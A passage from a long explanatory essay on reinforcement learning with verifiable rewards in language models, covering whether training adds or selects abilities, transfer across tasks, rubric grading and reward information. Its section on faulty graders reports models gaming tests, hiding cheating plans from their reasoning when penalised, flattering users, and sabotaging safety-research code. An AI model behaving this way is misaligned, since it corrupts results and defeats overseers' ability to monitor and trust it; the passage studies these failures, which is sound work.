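In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. There were too many solutions for people to read, so a small reasoning model judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its hardest judgments by hand.

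The base model again caught up on the ordinary measure, which checks only the final answer. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was largest on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have seen. It was much smaller on MATH-500 and another contest set, because the base model solved those problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its training used only maths problems with whole-number answers.

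Wen's team also explained how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and 30% of attempts use correct reasoning. The mean reward is 0.34. In a large group of answers, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.18 and flawed reasoning −0.51, so correct reasoning becomes more common. This works as long as correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, which may not hold for every problem.

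But in this argument, training makes existing correct reasoning more frequent, which is compatible with selection. In the team's own training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on faulty steps.

Yue's team had anticipated the objection about guessing, so they removed the easily guessed AIME problems and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. In five of six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Six cases is a tiny sample, and the model was smaller than Wen's. Yue's programming results are harder to dismiss, because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

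The evidence from programming is mixed, however. Wen and colleagues cite work by Yang Chen's team, which found that training produced significant gains at up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting advantage on a recent set of programming problems.

### Longer training and combined skills

Perhaps the models in Yue's study had not been trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of problem. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep such a long run stable, they used a KL penalty and periodically updated the reference model, as DeepSeek had.

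The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some tasks where the starting model was already strong, the trained model did worse over many attempts, as Yue's team would have predicted. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning adds after distillation.

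Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can build new skills by combining old ones. They invented operations on strings of letters, so that the model could not have seen them in pretraining, and first taught it each operation separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. Afterwards the model could also solve problems that chained more operations than it had practised. Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on problems that the starting model could not solve. The model suddenly began to solve some of them after a long period without progress, but it never solved others.

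The separate operations seem to be essential. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks to control exactly what each stage of training contained. Later training brought real improvement only when pretraining had already established the basic steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that adding a missing basic skill after pretraining took about as much training as pretraining itself. Its models with 8 billion weights needed a trillion tokens before they began to succeed even at combining two remembered facts.

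*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, that later training cannot bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. That is plausible for basic skills, but Yuan's experiment is a counterexample for combinations of them, unless the model is counted as already having every possible combination. That standard is too loose, because it would also mean that anyone who knows the rules of chess already has the ability to play like a grandmaster.

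### Problems the base model almost never solves

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every answer in the group is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed to address this.

In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem from the model and sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get the first success. They picked ten that the model had first solved after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that it had narrowly failed to solve in 256. They then trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to these 20 and resumed reinforcement learning on a selected range of problems.

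Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. So a small amount of help can expand what a model can solve. But the help came from a teacher's written solutions, and Yue's team had already found that distillation has this effect, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning could have done this alone.

Other researchers have tried to stop the narrowing without a teacher. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) adjusted the training to favour weights that can change slightly with little effect on performance. They report higher pass@256 with no loss of single-attempt accuracy.

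Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approached the question through the written reasoning of recent models, which sometimes contains strange phrases or words with altered meanings. A reward for the final answer does not directly reward or penalise the text before it, so they suspected that the language changes in this way when a model has to find a new way to solve a task.

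In one experiment, researchers trained three small base models five times each on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Before training, Qwen2.5 gave a correct answer 61% of the time, but it often carried on and wrote another question, so its last answer was wrong. Training raised its score from 20% to 79%, and about two-thirds of that gain came from learning to stop. Llama improved from about 8% to 23%, and Gemma from about 3% to 12%.

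The researchers then showed parts of the reasoning to other models and asked them to guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning learned from written examples. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Llama models from separate runs also had trouble following each other's reasoning, as did Gemma models, so each run had changed the reasoning in a different way.

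This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can move a model away from what its base model would write. But Llama and Gemma solved some of the problems before training, and Sullivan and Koller did not measure how many the models could solve in hundreds of attempts, so the improvement could still come from selecting existing abilities. Learning from written solutions also worked better for these two models than reinforcement learning did, with scores of 32% and 24%.

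### Watching the policy change in chess

In chess, unlike in ordinary language, researchers can list every possible next step and check which is best. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, therefore built small language models that read and write only chess moves. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing one. Finally, the team trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding a solution only if every move was right.

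The results looked like those in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 substantially, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly in all but the smallest of the four model sizes. But the researchers could also see how the probability of each legal move had changed.

If training only sharpened the policy, it would in effect raise every probability to the same power and rescale the results, so the order of the moves would never change. With a power of 2, for example, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would go to about 78%, 20% and 2%. On easy puzzles in the experiment, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, which sharpening alone can't do. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured, and both effects became more common as the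 puzzles got harder.

That explains how a model can find new solutions while its pass@16 hardly changes, since it starts solving some puzzles and stops solving others. It also makes the choice between adding and selecting abilities look too simple. A rare move with a probability of 4% has an 87% chance of turning up at least once in 50 attempts, so by Yue's standard the model could already find it.

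After training, the models considered more and better alternatives in their reasoning, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with lines of more than five moves. How well a model did after reinforcement learning depended closely on how well it had learned to predict human games. The team found the same relationship in a billion-weight language model that they trained on mathematics.

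Other evidence comes from the trained weights. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) split the change that training makes to each weight matrix into separate directions. Every ten steps, they kept only the strongest direction and discarded the others. The model earned less reward on its training problems but did almost as well on new ones. The researchers take this as support for the view that training mainly improves sampling. But a simple change to the weights can have complicated effects, so this result doesn't rule out new combinations of skills.

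AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, so it shows that reinforcement learning can improve a policy far beyond its starting point. But it had a search that found better moves than its network proposed, and an opponent that improved with it. Ordinary RLVR has neither, so it depends far more on the starting policy.

### The mathematical results of 2026

All these experiments used fairly small models and problems with known answers. In autumn 2026, much larger systems solved previously unsolved problems. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic published its own disproof in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that one of its Claude models had found the central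 algorithm without human input.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge guided the approach and Claude moved far ahead towards the end. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct.

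These systems cannot have recalled the solutions from pretraining, because no text contained them. That rules out the simplest version of the selection view, in which training only helps a model retrieve what it has read. Yue's version remains possible, because a base model that can write each step of a new argument might, in principle, occasionally put the steps together without any reinforcement learning.

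The proofs also don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The systems had strong base models and a lot of computing power for each problem, a mathematician guided the Riemann proof, and a proof checker can point out errors along the way. Sullivan and Koller credit recent advances, including the solution of long-standing mathematical problems, mainly to larger-scale reinforcement learning, but their experiments don't test this. A proper test would give the base model the same tools, guidance and computing power as the trained one, and compare what each could prove.

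For work of this length, selection alone could make an enormous difference. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who checked the Riemann proof, also confirmed a shorter version with 76,000 lines. If a model had to write that many lines without correcting any mistakes, and got each line right 99.99% of the time, it would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. At 99.999%, it would succeed almost half the time. A real system has better odds because it can use the checker to repair its errors, but small gains in reliability still add up over thousands of steps. Measuring pass@256 on such a problem would require 256 full attempts at a major proof, so the test that started this debate is impractical for the results that matter most.

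## How far the gains carry over to other tasks, 2025 and 2026

AlphaZero's skill at Go never helped it play chess, but developers of reasoning models are counting on practice in mathematics and programming to also improve a model at tasks it has never practised.

How much reinforcement learning improves a model on a new task depends on how much that task differs from the ones it was trained on. The new task may be a harder or altered version of a training task. It may be in another subject where a program can check the answers, such as multiple-choice medical questions. Or it may be work that no program can check, such as drafting legal advice.

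### The same task with different rules

In January 2025 Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on two tasks whose rules changed after training. One was a card game in which the model combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other was a navigation task in which the model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use left and right.

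The table shows the percentage of card problems solved and of navigation steps that were correct under the new rules.

| Task | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning left the model almost unable to navigate under the new rule, while reinforcement learning improved its navigation. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which preserves more of its existing abilities. But Chu's team had to start with supervised fine-tuning for reinforcement learning to work, and 15% on the card game is still a poor score.

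Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, got a less encouraging result. They replaced a real mathematical rule in each of a set of MATH problems with an invented one, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the invented rule. A model with 7 billion weights, trained with GRPO on ordinary MATH problems, scored 74.8% on a standard set and 41.2% on the altered one. In one problem, the invented rule put addition and subtraction before multiplication, but the model used the normal order.

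Three people checked a sample of 50 altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so only a few were faulty. But the team reported no score for the untrained model on the altered problems, so the drop may have little to do with reinforcement learning. The new rules were also harder to adopt than those in Chu's experiment, because the normal order of operations appears throughout a model's pretraining text, whereas the value of a queen varies between card games.

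### What a test on new problems can miss

Chen and colleagues also checked how much a test on new problems reveals, by training some models directly on the test problems. Their *Oracle Performance Gap* is the advantage a model gains from having practised on the test itself:

gap = (score after training on the test − score after normal training) / score after training on the test

These are the results for the model with 7 billion weights, in percent. DeepScaleR is a collection of competition maths problems, and HeadQA consists of healthcare exam questions.

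| Test | Untrained | Trained on the training problems | Trained on the test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the exact test questions made a difference of less than 1% on all four tests, when it would normally raise scores much more. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test problems are so alike that a good test score is weak evidence of generalisation. Another explanation is that the model is only rewarded for right answers and never sees a solution, so it has little to memorise. Longer training can still cause overfitting, as it did in Yue's experiment.

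With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was between 5% and 36%. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the fine-tuning had damaged the models. The larger model's score on MATH fell from 68.8% to 42.0% after training on a teacher model's worked solutions, whereas DeepSeek's distilled models had improved greatly after similar training.

Chen's team then tested models on problems less like the ones they had trained on. They trained five models, each on one of MATH's five difficulty levels. The models' average scores were all between 78.6% and 80.1%, but on the hardest level, the model trained on that level beat the average of the others by 9.1 points. The equivalent lead on the easiest level was only 2.6 points, so training on hard problems carried over to easy ones much better than the reverse.

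In another experiment, the team trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on five sets whose content was increasingly different. The larger model gained 7.3 points on the most similar set and 5.0 on the middle one, but lost 2.5 on the most distant. Each set had only 80 problems, so that loss amounts to two problems. The steady decline in gains across all five sets, which the smaller model also showed, is better evidence than the final loss.

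A model can also learn a shortcut that happens to earn the reward. In the activity scheduling puzzle, the goal is to pick as many non-overlapping activities as possible, and a few lines of code can solve it exactly. When researchers trained language models on this and a similar puzzle, scores rose under several rewards, but often because the models relied more on superficial rules of thumb. Choosing the shortest activities first, for example, often gives the right answer, but it fails when one short activity overlaps two longer ones that could both have fitted. The CoinRun agents that ran right instead of fetching the coin had a similar problem.

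### Other subjects with checkable answers

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied transfer between subjects by comparing 18 openly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They used 16 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge of fields such as law, medicine and finance. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

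Results varied widely around the averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects they were trained on. Three models lost more than 23 points each outside those subjects, and without them the average change there would be a gain of about 1.3 points.

Some scores are also too low to measure knowledge. One finance model's score fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test with yes, no or maybe answers, where guessing should get about a third right. Both versions probably failed to give their answers in the expected form.

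Hu and colleagues' own training runs are easier to interpret. They trained three copies of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using identical settings and 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-based subjects. Mathematics training raised the maths score by 3.1 points and lowered the score on everything else by 1.8. When they repeated the maths training with a Llama model, scores rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between the two figures is about five points in both cases, but for users it also matters whether scores elsewhere rise or fall.

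Training on mathematics helped with programming. Training on programming also helped with mathematics, but less consistently. Neither helped with law or medicine. The released models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge tests.

The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions. Hu's team suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the skills needed for the structured kind. Another possibility is that a small model can learn to reason more carefully from right-or-wrong rewards but can't learn medical facts from them, because a reward of 0 contains no information about what a drug does.

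Even so, this is more transfer than most game-playing agents showed. Practice in mathematics improved the programs a model wrote without further training, whereas a policy that had learned Breakout was useless at Pong until it was trained on that game too. These models had at most 32 billion weights, and most had trained on one or two subjects. The leading companies train much larger models on many kinds of task at once, but they rarely publish comparisons that show how much training on each kind improves performance on the others.

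### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based puzzle games that test whether a model can work out a task without instructions. The player must try actions, discover the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The games use no language and require only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and can block each other. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people could solve all of them.

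The score depends on whether an agent finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people. In spring 2026, according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, every model from the biggest laboratories scored below 1%. By November the best models had nearly solved the test, though their results depended on how much they could remember between moves.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
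|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses the company's own software to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress long sessions.

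Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapted set-up to score 100%. The standard scores are ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* for Astra and in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which appears to list each model's higher score.

Memory made a bigger difference than extra reasoning. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned before each move. In the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including with no reasoning.

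ARC Prize says that a future general intelligence should pass in the standard set-up. That set-up is reasonable for comparing companies, but the adapted scores seem fairer for a comparison with people, because people who play the games do not have their train of thought erased after every move.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the adapted set-up. DQN needed weeks of practice and a new network for each Atari game, whereas Astra starts a new game with the same weights it uses for everything else and adapts during the session without changing them, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Its notes record object positions, the effect of each control and a plan of moves, so it plans from rules it has worked out, as the Schema Network did in Breakout. However, the action count excludes all the reasoning it did between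 actions, just as EfficientZero's two hours of play excluded its imagined games.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public, so the company could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way.

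Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated case, and Ning agreed that Opus 5 had made some broader gains. If companies train on similar games, a new ARC-AGI-3 game is closer to a new Procgen level than to a new task. Handling such a game would still be a great improvement on the Breakout agents, which failed after a change of a few pixels.

Models that did well on static puzzles did not always do well on interactive ones. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the pattern behind a few example grids, but 5.8% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which is made up of interactive games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but reached 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3.

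ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as a general intelligence. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same result. A new employee also has to work out unwritten rules, but the goals are often vague and other people react to what the employee does.

### Checkable but hard to repeat

Games like these are easy to practise because a computer can restart them any number of times. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that being able to restart a task matters as much as being able to check the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he calls such tasks "grindable", meaning that a developer can run "lots of parallel rollouts against a deterministic and replayable simulator".

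His main example is *computer use*, in which a model operates ordinary programs and websites with a mouse and keyboard. It is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop, yet Patel thought progress had been much slower than in programming. A thousand agents can practise programming at once, each on an identical copy of the same software, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all practised the same purchase on its website.

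Identical copies matter because GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem. If a shop sells out of the item or changes its website between two attempts, the difference in reward may have nothing to do with what the agents did.

Developers can build copies of websites for agents to practise on, but Patel says this takes a lot of work. He says progress may also be slow because models see far less good visual data than text in pretraining, and because an hour of video takes up as much of a model's memory as a million tokens of text.

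Current models start with general knowledge that the agents in OpenAI's Universe lacked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* again listed computer use among the improvements.

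Progress on computer use has continued, but by this measure the gain was smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where the standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the same two models. That fits Patel's argument only loosely, because it is easier to gain points from 7.8% than from 65.7%, and GPT-6 Astra also nearly halved the time per task. A benchmark is also not a good test of his claim, since its designers have to make its tasks repeatable too. Patel himself expected rapid progress once AI could build accurate copies of common programs, so a rising score would not prove him wrong. A better test would compare models on live websites that they could not have practised on.

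Copies of websites won't help with starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Each attempt takes months or years, involves other people and happens only once. Patel says the companies are betting that training on enough repeatable tasks will produce an agent that can handle these too, and calls it an open question.

Patel's doubts come partly from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse with long texts if they trained on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not prepare a model for long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. The record on software is more favourable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in March 2024 its models could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later they could complete tasks that take 12 hours. However,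 even a 12-hour programming task is much easier to repeat than an election.

### Work that no program can check

Opinions differ more about work that has no automatic check. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI training, has guessed that performance on such work will level off at a lower point than on checkable tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) suspects that the model will do best where answers are verifiable and run into many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work.

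Anthropic disagrees, saying that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has followed the same upward curve. Its main evidence is that Claude, its family of models, had reached a 76% success rate by May 2026 on the most open-ended programming problems its own engineers bring, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models to suggest the next step instead. The best model of November 2025 suggested a better step than the researcher's 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The comparison with researchers favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, but this does not affect the improvement between models.

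The evidence has two other weaknesses as a reply to Ord. First, Claude also acted as the judge in both tests. Second, open-ended programming can still give feedback that a lawyer writing a contract doesn't get. In Anthropic's own example, an engineer asked Claude to find out why thousands of training jobs were crashing. Nobody told Claude how to do it, but it could change a setting, run a job and see whether it crashed.

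Anthropic's figures also show something like the chasm. One test, which has a precise score, measures how much faster a model can make a program run. Anthropic's models went from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company also had Claude agents design their own experiments on an AI safety problem. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting score and the best possible one, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue.

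These views may be compatible, because performance on uncheckable work could be rising quickly, yet falling further behind checkable work, and could eventually level off below it. We can't test Ord's guess with current scores, because a curve that will flatten later can look the same today as one that won't. Measuring the gap also requires reliable grades for open-ended work, which is hard to train on because such grades are lacking.

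### Rubrics and model judges

Developers have tried to make such work checkable by having a language model grade it. Asking the model for a single overall mark is simple but unreliable. Many developers now give the model a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria for each task, and it decides whether an answer meets each one. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model this way on medical and science questions and found that rubrics worked better than a single overall mark.

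Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes how the company applied this method to finance, law, consulting and operations. In one task, the model has to tell a board what it can approve now and what its lawyers still need to clear. A criterion that requires the exact phrase "sole forecast basis" would reject good answers that use other words, while one that only requires "a useful forecast update" would accept answers that don't mention the lawyers. Paper Instruments therefore specifies the facts an answer has to contain and allows any wording. It also writes a separate criterion for each independent achievement, so that a partly successful answer still earns some credit.

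Paper Instruments considered using records of real work but chose to generate all its tasks artificially, for two reasons. First, users often leave their assumptions unstated. If someone asks for the top ten medical technology companies and means the top ten by revenue, a rubric based on that conversation would penalise a model that ranked them by profit. Second, the company would have had to recreate the user's files and programs exactly so that the model could attempt the task several times, which is Patel's problem again.

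The training started from GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, and raised its scores on six tests of office work by an average of 4.1 points. That is far less than the 62 points R1-Zero gained on AIME, but GLM-5.3 Flash was already strong before this training, so the comparison does not show how much rubrics can improve a model. The trained model also outscored the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 on the company's own set of tasks. That set probably resembles the training tasks, so the result is weak evidence that the gains transfer to other offices.

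The way a developer presents a task can sometimes help a skill transfer. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) discusses an idea from Alex Zhang, who lets a model break a long task into smaller calls to itself and combine the results. An unfamiliar task can then look familiar, and a strategy the model learned on one task can work on another with the same structure. Hurley looked for cases in which this resemblance led a trained model to apply the wrong strategy and found no reliable sign of it. Zhang's approach may eventually help with office work, but somebody still has to grade the combined result.

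### When the grader is wrong

Any automatic grader makes mistakes, and models trained with reinforcement learning tend to learn to exploit them. Suppose a model judge accepts 60% of a model's careful, plainly written memos and 70% of its confident memos that contain an error. GRPO will give the confident, flawed memos a higher average advantage, so they will become more common, and the reward will rise while the memos get worse. Wen's argument requires good reasoning to earn the reward more often than flawed reasoning, and a judge like this doesn't meet that condition.

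The same thing can happen when people do the grading. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably contributed to the problem.

Programs that check answers are harder to fool, but language models have done it. A model that has to make software pass its tests may change the tests, or write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model in training that often cheated on programming tasks and wrote in its reasoning that it was going to. When they penalised it for writing this, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its plans in its reasoning.

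The CoastRunners boat's habit of circling a lagoon was confined to one game, but a language model uses the same weights for every task, so its bad habits can transfer along with its skills. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

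Their most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour largely disappeared, probably because it no longer associated cheating with being a harmful system.

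## What the training costs in experience and computing power, 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempted answers, 512 in each of its 10,400 training steps. Competitors in the AIME get an average of 12 minutes per problem. At that speed, a person would need about 120 years without a break to attempt that many answers. Pretraining had made the first correct answers easy to find, but the model still needed millions of attempts to learn to produce them reliably.

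Newer models practise longer tasks, so each attempt takes more computing power. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes Microsoft's figures for a million attempts from one day of a training run. The median attempt took seven minutes for maths and science problems and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model went through about 249 rounds of acting and reading the result.

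### How much a reward can teach

Toby Ord, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), argued that reinforcement learning offers a model far less information than pretraining does for the same amount of computing. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average this many bits:

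H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When an attempt is marked only right or wrong, the result carries on average 1 bit of information if the model has a 50% chance of success, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A success on a 1% problem carries 6.6 bits, but about 99 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure carries almost nothing. The average is also 0.08 bits at 99%, which is a problem for developers who want to make a fairly reliable model extremely reliable.

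In pretraining, the model is given the correct next token after every prediction. That token provides about 16 bits of information if the model treats 100,000 possible tokens as equally likely, and about 11 if it accounts for how common each one is. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, because the model can already predict much of the text. As a check, Ord used rough figures for GPT-4. Its weights can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits and it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or about 3 bits of storage per token.

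| Tokens per attempt | Chance of success | Information per attempt | Information from pretraining on as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 bit | 30,000 times as much |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.08 bits | about 370,000 times as much |
| 1 million | 50% | 1 bit | 3 million times as much |
| 1 million | 1% | 0.08 bits | about 37 million times as much |

The shorter length is typical of hard maths problems. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour and a half would use a million tokens. For projects that last a month, he cites the programmer Steve Newman's point that one bit of learning per month is slow progress.

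Ord also gives several reasons not to take these ratios too literally. They compare upper limits on what a model could learn from each kind of training, and it may learn much less from either. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a program works is always relevant to learning to program, while a lot of pretraining goes into predicting details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

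Getting little information may even be an advantage. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model only as much as the outcome requires, so it overwrites less of what the model already knows. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found evidence for this in 2025. When they trained models to the same level on a new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from its original ones.

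But if the ratios are even roughly right, reinforcement learning's success since 2024 is odd. Ord's best guess is that it produces great skill in a narrow area and little breadth. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their developers had not looked for, because pretraining covered thousands of subjects nobody had chosen. Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning. The weak transfer from mathematics to law and medicine in small models fits this view. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, which fits it less well unless OpenAI trained the model on similar games.

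### Testing the argument with small adapters

If rewards carry so little information, a model should need very few adjustable numbers to store it. John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, tested this with colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small *adapter*. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. At rank 1, the smallest setting, a matrix with 16.8 million weights (4,096 × 4,096) gets 8,192 adjustable numbers.

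*sft v rl* (2025) gives Schulman's calculation that training on 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million adjustable weights, which should be more than enough to hold it. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that rank-1 adapters matched full training on MATH and GSM8K in both learning speed and final score. According to Hugging Face's guide of the same name, LoRA can match full training with about 67% of the computation.

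Rewards containing at most 40 kilobytes of information were enough to improve a model's mathematics considerably. This supports Ord's claim that rewards carry little information, but weakens the conclusion that they can't teach much. The model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so the result may not hold for skills it would have to learn from scratch.

### What more computing power buys

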